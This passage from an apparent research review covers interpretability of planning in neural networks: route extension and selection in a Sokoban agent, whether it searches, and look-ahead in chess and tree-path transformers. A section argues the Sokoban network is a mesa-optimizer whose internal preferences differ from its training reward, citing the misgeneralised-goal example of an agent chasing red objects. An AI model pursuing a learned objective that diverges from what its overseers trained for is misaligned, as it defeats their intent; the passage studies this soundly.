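To check the labels, a linear regression predicted each channel's activation from the current board and the agent's future moves. The correlation with the real activation averaged 66% for box-movement channels, 51% for agent-movement channels (including the next-action ones) and 48% for combined channels. With the current board alone, it was 21%, 13% and 23%, so most of the fit comes from future moves. The unlabelled channels reached 40%, against 16% from the board alone, so they may also carry some of the plan. They are not sharply distinct from the combined channels, which make up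 half of the path channels.

An ablation supports the grouping better than the regression does. The researchers replaced the activations of one group of channels with values cached from a single step and measured the fall in the solve rate on medium levels:

| Channels replaced | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

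Losing the random subset hurts the agent about four times as much as losing the group of other channels, although the two are the same size. The 37 other channels include the eight next-action channels, which the agent needs to choose a sensible move. The test must therefore remove what a channel has accumulated over earlier steps while still letting the network recompute the channel from the current step.

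Another test measured how often editing a group of channels made the agent take a randomly chosen action. The success rate ranged from 53.2% for agent-movement channels to 99.7% for next-action channels. Even 53.2% is well above the 7% that editing with the agent-direction probe achieved on hard levels, although the two tests differ.

### From plan to move

The network derives most of the agent's walk from the box pushes. The agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so a kernel from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel copies each mark one square up. The agent-movement channels then extend a path from the agent to the box. The previous section gave this dependence on box pushes as one possible reason why edits to the agent's path have so little effect, and the weights support it.

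In this copy, this particular box-down channel marks a planned push with a negative number. Its kernels into the gates i and o have positive weights, so both gates become negative. Suppose both gates are −0.8 and j is 0.9. Ignoring what remains of the old cell value, the new one is −0.72. Its tanh is −0.62, and multiplying that by o gives +0.49. The agent-down channel marks the same push with a positive number. A negative activation therefore means "rejected" only in a channel that marks plans with positive values. The rest of this section uses that convention.

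The network extracts one move from the full path within the three ticks of a step. On the first tick, a channel in the top layer detects the agent's square. On the second, one of four "grid-next-action" channels, one per direction, becomes strongly active on that square. Agent-movement channels for the same direction activate it, and those for the other directions inhibit it. Max-pooling then spreads this activity over the whole board, and on the third tick the output layer reads the result from four "pooled-next-action" channels.

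### A level with two equal routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes to test how the network picks one. The box's target lies two squares down and two squares to the right, with a wall square in the middle and walls just beyond the two corners. The agent has enough room to get behind the box, so it can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

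The encoder kernels start both routes at the box and at the target. They activate the box-down channel at the box and just below it, and the box-right channel at the box and just to its right. Working backward from the target, they activate box-right just to its left and box-down just above it, since a box on either square needs only one more push to reach the target.

Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these segments one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues found two types:

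- Linear kernels connect a direction's channels with each other. If box-down is active at a square, the forward kernel activates it at the next square down, and the backward kernel activates it at the next square up.
- Turn kernels connect different directions. If box-down is active at a square, the box will arrive on the square below, so the kernel activates box-right there. The same kernel also works backwards, from the push after the corner to the push before it.

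The linear kernels have larger weights, so a route normally continues straight and turns only where it can't. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, adds that turns appear next to walls or next to squares where another direction is already active.

The next table shows the two routes step by step. The activations are invented for illustration, but their signs and the order of events follow the mechanisms in the weights. To make the steps easier to see, each tick extends a segment by only one square, and the encoder marks only the nearest square. The last two columns give the strength of the two directions on the box's square.

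| Tick | What happens on the two routes | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The encoder marks the box's square in both directions, and the squares above and to the left of the target | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2 | Each segment grows by one square, and the segments meet at the two corners | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 3 | The linear kernels overshoot the corners and the target, and negative input there cancels the overshoot | 0.58 | 0.42 |
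| 4 | Both routes are complete, and down strengthens at the box | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 5 | Right weakens at the box | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 6 | Right falls below zero at the box | 1.14 | −0.14 |

The cancellation on tick 3 happens because a linear kernel has no information about where a route should end. In the network, the kernels extend a finished box-right route past its ends, and the encoder and entity channels offset this with negative values at targets, walls and squares next to boxes.

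The last two columns show a winner-takes-all mechanism. The kernels between channels for different directions have negative weights at the same square, so each direction inhibits the others. In the example, each value becomes 1.5 times itself minus half of the other value. The sum stays at 1, but the difference doubles on every tick, from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.16, until one direction has suppressed the other. The forward kernel then carries the suppressed direction's negative value along the rest of its route, so that route fades.

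In the real level, the two routes also began with similar activations, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within the first steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active, just as both numbers in the example would grow without the subtraction. So the choice between equal routes depends on small differences in their initial activation.

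A 3×3 kernel can move information only one square per layer, but the network has path channels for each box direction in several layers, so a route can grow by more than one square per tick. On a 20×20 level, route segments extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four steps. This limited speed would explain why thinking steps help, because each one gives the segments three more ticks to meet.

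### Backing out of a dead end

Sometimes a segment grows into a part of the board that leads nowhere. Taufeeque and colleagues traced one such case on a 20×20 level:

1. A segment grows backwards from the target and reaches a junction. It could go on straight up, along the box-down channel, or turn into the box-right channel. The linear kernel is stronger, so it goes up.
2. At a wall it has to turn, and it continues along the box-right channel until it meets a second wall.
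3. The gate o becomes strongly negative at the second wall, and the box-right channel turns negative there.
4. The extension kernels treat negative values just as they treat positive ones. The segment grew against the direction of the pushes, so the forward kernel carries the negative value back along it towards the junction.
5. At the junction, box-down weakens and no longer suppresses box-right. The segment grows along the alternative route and meets the one coming from the box.

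The network undoes a route with the same kernels it uses to extend routes. These kernels must therefore run in both directions.

The researchers tested the explanation by forcing the activation at the second wall to be positive. The route no longer retreated, and the final plan ran straight through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for similar cases, in which a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step just after a neighbour had turned negative. Forcing the neighbour to be positive prevented the loss in 85% of cases in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones. They note that negative values in short-term channels also serve the winner-takes-all mechanism and help the agent avoid positions it cannot recover from. They did not separate those cases, so their account of pruning is well supported in the long-term channels but only partly tested in the short-term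 ones.

The work began with a simpler network that uses a related algorithm. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a recurrent convolutional network that spreads negative values out of a maze's dead ends. If all the values reaching an intersection are negative, the intersection turns negative and the filling continues, but if any are positive, it turns positive. Those mazes have no loops, so only one path connects two points, and filling the dead ends is enough to find it. A Sokoban board often has several routes from a box to a target, so the Sokoban network needs the winner-takes-all inhibition to settle on one.

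### Keeping two moves for one square

A box may have to cross the same square twice, going right the first time and down the second. If winner-takes-all applied to every path channel, the first push would erase the second from the plan. The network avoids this by using two sets of channels and applying winner-takes-all only among the short-term ones. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead. Long-term channels, which make up seven of the 20 box-movement channels, predict moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead.

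Taufeeque and colleagues followed one such pair of pushes through the gates:

- Before the first push, a short-term channel marks "right" at the square and a long-term channel marks "down". The long-term channel sends positive input to a short-term box-down channel, but the active short-term "right" forces that channel's gate j towards zero, so nothing gets in.
- When the agent pushes the box right, the short-term "right" disappears, and so does its negative input to j.
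- The gate opens, and "down" moves from the long-term channel into the short-term one, where it can guide the next push.

The network also has to erase each move from the plan once the agent has made it. Encoder kernels that detect the agent and the boxes feed into the path channels with the opposite sign to the plan. When the agent or a box appears in its new position, this input cancels the step just taken.

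### A transition model without a prediction loss

A transition model gives the state that follows from a state and an action. The agent's model-free training did not require it to learn one, but the extension kernels encode the rule that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. The turn kernels encode that the agent can then push the box in another direction, and the copying kernels encode that the agent has to stand behind the box. The negative input at walls excludes pushes that the game forbids.

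Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as "part of a learned transition model". They are only part of one because they describe how a single box moves along a route, and the input that stops them comes from static features of the board. By themselves, they do not imply that pushing one box clears or blocks the way for another. The kernels also combine the rules of Sokoban with a preference for going straight. Turning is equally legal, but the straight kernels are stronger. A network trained on log-loss to predict the next board would have reason to favour straight routes only to the extent that the player whose moves it observed did.

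Reward can produce such kernels because a wrong rule leads to failed plans. If a kernel placed a box one square off, routes would run into walls, the agent would solve fewer levels, and the gradient would correct the weight. Every square shares the same kernels, so a push anywhere on any level trains them. This argument probably applies less well to networks that must learn each position separately.

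The theorem by Richens and colleagues does not cover an agent with a single task, and it does not show where an agent keeps its model or whether the agent uses it. In the Sokoban network, researchers have identified the weights that hold the model, and removing or altering the signals that pass through them changes the plan. Training with reward on a single task can therefore produce a partial transition model, at least if the task requires planning over many different boards.

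### Larger boards and stronger kernels

The original network fails on zig-zag levels larger than 15×15, even with extra thinking steps. It solves the 20×20 level with the dead end but fails on 30×30 and 40×40 versions. On the 40×40 level, activation in the path channels weakens with each square added to a route, so the route cannot extend beyond 10 to 15 squares, however many thinking steps the network takes.

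If fading is the cause, stronger kernels should help. Without further training, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.2 the kernels that carry hidden states between layers and between ticks. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the dead-end level up to 40×40.

The scaling factor has to be chosen with care, as a simplified calculation shows. If a route keeps 80% of its strength with each new square, 11% remains after ten squares. Scaling the kernels by 1.2 raises the ratio to 96%, and 66% remains after ten squares. Scaling them by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so activations would grow with distance. In the real network, larger factors could also help, but they made it brittle. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 level entered a loop that it could not back out of, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step.

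The network succeeds on larger boards when researchers scale the kernels of all its channels, which confirms that it otherwise fails there because its signals are weak, not because a rule is missing. This is weaker evidence about the path channels in particular, because scaling only their kernels worked less well. The other channels must therefore help extend the plan in some way that the account does not yet cover.

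### Other networks

The analysis covers a single network, and another training run could in principle have found a different algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident that any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning would learn the same one, but they say they cannot prove it. They think so because networks that different groups trained independently perform similarly and benefit from extra thinking time, though similar behaviour is only weak evidence of a shared algorithm. They add that a transformer, a ResNet or a network trained on another game might learn something else.

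*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) provides some evidence from a different recurrent design. Its Sokoban networks have eight ConvLSTM modules per layer that exchange information. The paper uses probes like those of Bush and colleagues to read the agent's future moves, and compares a two-layer network with a four-layer one. The four-layer network's plan was more complete at first, but the two-layer network caught up over the next steps, and the two solved nearly the same share of levels. This would be expected if a plan grows with each pass through a layer and memory carries it to the next step. Probes cannot show whether these networks extend their plans with the same kinds of kernels.

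### What the weights do not yet explain

The linear kernels show a clear pattern of plan extension when averaged. Taufeeque and colleagues also displayed the individual kernels between box-down channels, and many had this pattern, but most did not. Several kernels act on the same gate at once, so their sum may show the pattern more clearly than the individual kernels do.

The account of how the network plans a route for one box is more complete than the account of how it organises a whole level. The agent sometimes pushes one box a few squares, turns to a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers do not know how or when the network decides to switch boxes. Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, also sometimes change which plan the network selects, and the new choice does not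 follow the optimal solution.

Several standard interpretability methods did not work well on this network, including pruning it to its essential connections, automated circuit search, and sparse autoencoders, which try to split activations into simpler features. The researchers also had little success writing the algorithm as an explicit causal graph, which would have let them test whether the mechanisms they had found were sufficient. Their evidence consists of separate interventions that each support one mechanism, and they have no complete program whose play they could compare with the network's.

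## Whether the Sokoban agent searches and what it values

The weights show how the Sokoban network extends, prunes and chooses routes, but researchers disagree about whether this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues describe the process in their agent as a parallel search that runs forward from boxes and backward from targets. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their agent did not search. In 2025, four of them studied the same network again and called it a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself pursues an objective by internal optimisation. Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), so differences between the two networks could explain part of the disagreement.

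Search, as defined earlier, requires a network to generate candidate plans, evaluate them and select the one with the highest value. Of these steps, evaluation is the hardest to show.

### What plan revision shows

Bush and colleagues used their probes to follow the plan from tick to tick in hand-made levels. In one level, the first decoded plan is to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target. This cannot work because the box would block the corridor, so the agent could not get beside it for the next push or reach another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the plan changes to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the plan at first is to push two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes can reach only that target, and by the fifth tick the plan has a route for the other box to a different target.

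Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as evaluation, since the agent abandons plans with bad consequences. They call the evidence qualitative, and it consists of a few examples of each pattern in levels designed to make plans easy to see. The examples do show that the network responds to more than route length, since the corridor plan was shorter and part of the problem with it involved a different box.

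These results do not show that the network compared two plans, because a network with a single plan could detect a fault in it, such as a box with no room behind it, and revise that part. Bush and colleagues also added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, and the agent formed a new route. A network without memory would do the same if it computed a new plan from each image.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which their network tries indefinitely to push two boxes onto the same target. They describe this failure under the heading of Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem for planners that work on each subgoal separately. A planner that compared complete plans by their outcomes should reject one that leaves a target empty. The network therefore handles such conflicts between boxes unreliably, and its method looks more like a learned repair than a general check of consequences.

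### The evidence against search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan by training linear probes to predict the critic's output. The table gives the share of the variance in that output that each kind of probe explained, as a range across layers.

| Probe reads | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| The whole board | 97.7–99.7% |
| The average of each channel over the board | 95.2–99.5% |
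| One square | 41.0–79.2% |

The probes therefore predict the critic's value very well. But when the researchers inspected the one-square probes by eye, they found no pattern showing the values of different plans.

This is weak evidence against search. The critic outputs one number for the current state, which estimates the return from the agent's own future behaviour. A network that compares two routes for a box needs a score for each, but those scores need not be in the critic's units. The critic's output also does not feed back into the recurrent layers, so it cannot select a route during play.

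The researchers also compared the network with A\*, which they had used to find the shortest solutions. A\* repeatedly expands a node, meaning that it takes the most promising arrangement of player and boxes and works out which arrangements can follow from it. Its heuristic, or estimate of the remaining distance, was the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target. If the network searched in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* expands more nodes. The two numbers were at best weakly correlated, and the researchers took this to mean that the network and A\* rely on different heuristics.

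A parallel search's running time probably would not follow the A\* count. If two boxes could each stand on any of 20 squares, A\* might have to consider up to 400 combinations, one at a time, whereas a convolutional network can extend a route for each box simultaneously over those 20 squares. The network's running time would depend mainly on the length of the routes, which agrees with the earlier finding that the agent needed about one more thinking step for every four squares of corridor. The A\* comparison is therefore evidence against a serial search through arrangements of the whole board, but not against a parallel search for routes.

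The 2024 probes were also poorly suited to finding rival plans. They assigned each square one direction, so they could not show two directions competing on the same square. Their training data excluded the first five steps of each episode, but in the level with two equal routes, the competition was over by the second step.

Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledged most of this uncertainty, writing that the network might search with a different heuristic and that the rest of their evidence was compatible with both search and gradual refinement of a plan.

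### Telling refinement from search

The 2025 analysis by Taufeeque and colleagues provides the evidence of competing plans that was missing in 2024. Two complete routes for the same box are active together, and the winner-takes-all kernels suppress one of them. The table compares what to expect from a network that revises a single plan and from one that searches.

| Observation | Revising one plan | Search | Found in the Sokoban network |
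|---|---|---|---|
| The plan improves with extra ticks | Expected | Expected | Yes |
| The plan changes when a route is blocked | Expected | Expected | Yes |
| Two routes for one box are active together | Not expected | Expected | Yes |
| Both routes survive if the inhibition between them is removed | Not expected | Expected | Yes, in one level |
| The route with the higher return wins, even if the other has a head start | Not required | Expected | No, in one level |

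The network thus generates candidates and selects among them, at least when it routes a single box. The evidence for the last row, evaluation, comes from the longer-route experiment described below.

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and plan-extension kernels in all four of the additional DRC(3,3) networks they examined, which had different random starting weights. Most also showed the inhibition between directions. In the original network, this inhibition emerged by about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, so the network learned to choose between routes early. Most of the benefit from thinking steps had appeared by 70 million training steps.

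In an appendix, the researchers list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic that decides what to expand next, and a value function that decides which plan to follow. They say parts of the network correspond to all four. The extension kernels are a plausible partial transition model, and the greater strength of the straight kernels acts as a heuristic. The correspondence is most doubtful for the value function.

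### Path activation as a Q function

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the activation of a path channel resembles a Q function, which gives the expected future reward of taking an action in a state. The backward kernels carry positive activation from a target towards the box, much as the Bellman equation carries the value of a good outcome back to the actions that lead to it. The winner-takes-all mechanism then picks the direction with the higher activation.

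The likeness is incomplete because the activations do not account for how long a route takes. Suppose the last box in a level can reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13, and the agent pushes it one square per step. With the training rewards, step cost and discount, the correct Q value of the first push is about 8.5 on the short route and 6.5 on the long one. Taufeeque and colleagues report no corresponding difference in the path channels.

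Activation fades along very long routes, as it did on the 40×40 board, but a discount would produce a different pattern. A discounted value is lowest far from the target and rises on the way there, whereas in the network, a segment that starts at a box is strongest at the box and weakens as it grows towards the target.

The network still usually takes the short route because shorter routes connect sooner. If both ends of a route grow by one square per tick, a 7-square route connects after about 4 ticks and a 13-square route after about 7, so the short route can suppress the long one before the long one is complete. This preference comes from the time activation takes to spread, so the network doesn't need to represent length explicitly.

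The preference for straight routes has a similar origin. When a box has to turn a corner, the agent must walk from behind the box to its side, which takes at least two steps and so adds a penalty of at least 0.2. Stronger straight kernels reduce this penalty. The step penalty has thus plausibly shaped the weights, although the path activations do not track it during play.

### Making the network take the longer route

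Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation in a level with exactly these two route lengths, 13 squares on the left and 7 on the right. Before the episode began, they wrote both routes into the hidden state, except for two squares of each. The network completed both routes. The left route had the higher activation because the straight kernels extended it, so the network kept it and deleted the shorter one. When the researchers left out three squares on the left and two on the right, the network kept the right route instead.

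In this level, the network favours the route closer to completion over the shorter one. Bush and colleagues also made their agent take a long route, but they did it by marking the short route's squares as ones to avoid. Here the researchers marked both routes as good and only removed the short route's usual time advantage.

The result comes from one level and a hidden state the network would probably never reach on its own. It shows what the selection mechanism responds to, but it does not show that the agent takes needlessly long routes in ordinary play. The researchers call the difference between the network's preferences and the training reward benign.

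### Where the critic's estimate may come from

The critic does have to account for the number of steps left, because training pushes its output towards the actual return. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that it "likely counts how many squares are active in the path channels". If the agent will solve the level, the value before discounting is the reward still to come minus 0.1 for each remaining step. With two boxes left and 20 steps to go, that is 2 for the boxes, plus 10 for finishing the level, minus 2 for the steps, which equals 10.

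A linear readout can compute the step penalty from an average. If a channel is 1 on each of 20 planned squares and 0 on the other 80, its average over the board is 0.2, and multiplying that by −10 gives the penalty of −2. This would explain why the 2024 probes did almost as well on channel averages as on the whole board, and why a probe that read one square did much worse.

The probes support the proposal but do not establish it. The number of boxes still off their targets is also preserved by averaging, and it changes the value a lot over the course of a level. A correlation with the critic's output does not show which of these quantities the critic uses. A direct test would be to activate ten extra squares in the path channels, without changing the board, and check whether the critic's estimate falls by about 1.

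If the proposal is right, the critic's estimates reflect the length of the plan that the network has already formed, while the competition between routes ignores length. During training, these estimates help adjust the weights that govern the competition, but they don't affect it during play.

### The case for calling it a mesa-optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that a training process, called the base optimizer, produces. The base objective is what training rewards, here the return, and the mesa-objective is what the trained network uses to choose among its options.

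The definition depends on how a system works internally, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so; a person optimised it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from what the system does. Any object has a behavioural objective, even if it is as trivial as behaving like a bottle cap.

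They also predict where mesa-optimizers should arise. Let P be the total optimisation that training can supply, and N the number of situations that each need their own policy. Training can either tune the network for each situation or build in the ability to optimise by x at run time, at a cost of f(x). Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

When an agent is trained on N situations, tuning is divided among them, while run-time optimisation benefits each one in full. More run-time optimisation is worth building as long as one more unit of it takes less than N units of training. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and Sokoban levels are not wholly separate situations, since they share the same rules. But a training set of 900,000 levels does favour run-time optimisation, as the model predicts. The network's memory does too, and Hubinger and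 colleagues list memory as another favourable condition.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a Sokoban-playing DRC network with 1.29 million parameters, built on an architecture from that same year, is proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They point to its internal planning process and to a learned value function that differs from the training reward. An earlier paper had argued that transformers optimise a linear-regression loss on the examples in their input, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not count that as agentic behaviour. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, the Sokoban network's options would be routes, its kernels would carry out the search, and a route's activation would be its score.

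### The case against

The longer-route experiment both supports this argument and poses a problem for it. An objective function over routes scores each complete route, so the ranking of two routes doesn't depend on how the search found them. But the network chose the 13-square route over the 7-square route when both had two squares missing, and chose the shorter one when the longer one had three missing. The activation that determined the choice therefore depended partly on the order in which the routes were built. The experiment is good evidence that the network's preferences differ from the training reward, but poor evidence that activation measures how good a route is.

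The claim is easier to defend with a simpler objective. Breadth-first search, which explores outwards from a starting point one step at a time, finds a shortest path without comparing path lengths. It only needs to test whether it has reached the goal. The Sokoban network may have a similar objective, in which a route scores 1 if it links a box to a target without hitting an obstacle and 0 otherwise. On this reading, the network searches for routes to a goal but does not rank successful routes by their return. It would therefore satisfy a loose version of the definition of search, but not the part that requires selecting the plan with the highest value.

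It is also unclear whether the network represents even this simple goal explicitly. A\* has a separate goal test, which a programmer can replace without changing the rest of the algorithm. In the network, the goal seems to consist of encoder kernels that start routes at targets, other signals that stop routes at targets and walls, and extension kernels that fit the rules of Sokoban. "Connect boxes to targets" may be the researchers' summary of what these parts do together, which would make it a behavioural objective.

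Bush and colleagues found that their agent formed routes even on boards with no player, which they take as evidence that it searches with the implicit goal of connecting boxes and targets. A fixed routine that runs whenever boxes and targets are in view would also form these routes.

An experimenter could help separate these readings by changing the encoder so that it responds to some other object as it now responds to targets. If the network then planned competent routes to that object on new boards, the goal would be separable from the planning machinery that serves it. If the plans broke down, the goal and the procedure would be much harder to tell apart. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated some of this difficulty, noting that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

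They were mainly concerned with networks whose abilities carry over to new situations but whose objectives do not. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and later heads for red objects that are not doors. The Sokoban network has so far failed differently. On boards much larger than those in training, it still extends routes to connect boxes to targets, but the activation along them fades before they meet.

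## Planning in networks trained by prediction, before and after reward training

The Sokoban network learned its routes, and the competition between them, from reward. A network trained with log-loss to predict a good player's moves might learn the same things. If so, a network can learn to plan from any target that is hard to predict without planning. Researchers have tested networks trained on targets that are more or less closely tied to reward, from the best action in a task to ordinary text.

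### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer, a network that uses attention to combine information from different parts of its input. Each training example contains a record D of states, actions and rewards from one task, a new state s, and a label a\*, the action that a player who knew the task would take in s. Training lowers −log M(a\* | s, D), where M(a\* | s, D) is the probability the network gives to a\*. They call the trained network a Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

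This is the same objective as in Ortega and colleagues' imitation of an informed expert, and it has the same minimiser:

M(a | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) π\*_τ(a | s)

Here τ is the task and π\*_τ its optimal policy. In a bandit, sampling from this output is therefore Thompson sampling.

In tasks with several steps, a network that samples each action afresh can keep switching between guesses about the task, as Ortega and colleagues pointed out. Lee and colleagues' theorem therefore assumes an extra input, a list of other states from the same task with the optimal action in each. At test time, the network's own earlier moves replace that list. If it has gone left, it predicts as though left had been optimal, which keeps it on the same guess. With this change, and if the network fits the training distribution exactly, its behaviour has the same distribution as posterior sampling. The experiments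 used the simpler version without the extra input.

On five-armed bandits with 500 pulls, the network's regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues also trained it on bandits whose arms share a hidden linear structure, using data collected by plain Thompson sampling. It then explored almost as well as an algorithm that knew the structure, and far better than plain Thompson sampling. In a 10×10 room with a hidden goal, it reached a higher final return than RL². That comparison is loose because RL² had four episodes to adapt, while the online test ran for 40.

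The labels limit how well such a network can explore, because each one gives the right action for a player who already knows the task and has nothing to find out. In the oracle bandit of Kuo and colleagues, a player who knows the winning arm never pulls the oracle. The label is therefore always one of the ten ordinary arms, and the minimiser of log-loss gives the oracle a probability of zero. A network trained to that minimum would have to find the winning arm by trial, for little more than half the return of a player who pulls the oracle first. Training with the same loss on the Bayes-optimal action would remove this limit, as when Duan and colleagues trained a network to copy the Gittins rule.

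Lee and colleagues' tests measure behaviour, so they don't show whether the network looks ahead. It may not need to, since the best move in an open room follows from the direction of the goal.

### Predicting the result of a chess search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations from the current position and visits the promising ones most often. The network's policy output learns by log-loss to match the share of visits the search gave each move. A second output learns to predict the result of the game.

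Interpretability researchers remove the search and study the network alone, which then makes a single forward pass per position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, note that the version they studied learned from searches run with an earlier network. Reward for its own moves never adjusted its weights, but its training targets came from a system that looks ahead and had improved by playing games. It therefore had to predict in one pass what a search had found in many passes.

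They collected 22,500 puzzles with a single winning line that this network solves and a smaller one does not. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and one position for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would store a future move at the square where the piece will land. They tested this with activation patching:

1. They altered the board slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network preferred a different move.
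2. They ran the network on both boards.
3. They copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered board's run into the original run.
4. They measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. Log odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the move's probability.

The third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Patching the square where it lands, at layer 10, reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55.

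The researchers also found an attention head, a component that copies information between positions, that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Zeroing that one connection cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the third move was a rook move, for instance, they blocked the rook heads from reading the square where the rook would land. Such cuts lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

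This causal evidence shows that log-loss alone can produce look-ahead, at least when the network has a search to imitate. But it covers a special class of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the full collection, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually to take a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

### One line of play or several

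Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line, so they did not test whether the network compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) selected 609 puzzles that had two roughly equal options and in which the network gave each option a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other.

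Part of that effect is automatic, because the probabilities sum to one and lowering one move's probability raises the others'. The effect is still informative because damage to a later move changed the choice between the first moves, which means both lines influence the output. The experiment doesn't show that the network assigns each line a value and picks the higher one. The case for search in the Sokoban network has the same weakness.

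Cruz also found effects from the player's fifth move and faint effects from the seventh, counting both sides' moves. The head that carries information back from the third move also carried it back from these later moves. Its effect depended on the pattern of squares and was largest when the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. In three-move puzzles where each move went to a different square, patching any single head had little effect. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

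### When the network finds the move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network by reading a move from every layer, which they did by switching off the later layers' contributions and passing the activations to the policy output. In some puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Under selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

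The look-ahead was still present in these "forgotten" puzzles. Patching the third move's square again had unusually large effects, though somewhat smaller than before, and a probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles. The right move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. In 97.0% of cases, the network's value output was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move it chose, but a single pass through the network does not use these values to choose a move.

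Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They added a vector to the activations near the end of the network, which reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. They don't know how the network implements the preference. Their measures of safety come from a conventional chess engine.

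The training target did not cause the forgetting, because the training search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average when run on the forgotten puzzles. Such positions were presumably too rare in training to outweigh a tendency that usually helps. The last layer still improves play overall, since the policy read one layer earlier plays about 600 rating points worse.

Sandmann and colleagues ask whether likelihood-based training can produce networks that reliably use computed solutions instead of habits. Reward training has a similar weakness, because rare positions contribute little to the average return, just as they contribute little to the average likelihood.

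### Predicting a path through a tree

Leela's training data came from a system that plays to win. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a network whose training data involved no game, opponent or search. The network receives the edges of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal leaf and the root. It then predicts the nodes on the path from root to goal, one at a time.

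At a fork, a network must trace the tree to tell which child leads to the goal. A network that could not trace it would do no better than assign each child a probability of one half, for a log-loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Log-loss therefore penalizes a lack of look-ahead at the step where it is needed, whereas a reward learner that guesses wrong at the first fork may learn only at the end that something went wrong.

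The network has six layers and 1.2 million parameters, close to the size of the Sokoban agent. After training on 150,000 trees, it predicted the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. Suppose the path is 3, 8, 5, 12, and the network stands at 3 with 12 as its goal. It finds the next node as follows:

1. The first layer gathers each edge into one position, so the position for 12 also records its parent, 5. It also copies the goal into the position where the network will make its prediction.
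2. An attention head in the second layer finds the edge that ends at 12 and copies the parent, 5.
3. A head in the third layer finds the edge that ends at 5 and copies 8, which is the child of 3 that leads to the goal.

Each later layer can climb one more level, so six layers cover five edges. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores the resulting path segments at positions that hold no other useful information, such as commas, and the last layers join them. If that fails too, the network favours child nodes that have children of their own, which is often correct.

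Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climbing mechanism by causal scrubbing, which replaces part of a network's activity on one input with activity from another input that should have the same meaning. They took two trees that share the node a given head should find, and swapped the head's output between them. The network kept almost all of its performance for paths of up to five edges. Replacing the stored segments had no effect on paths of up to four edges, hardly any at five, and a significant effect on longer paths.

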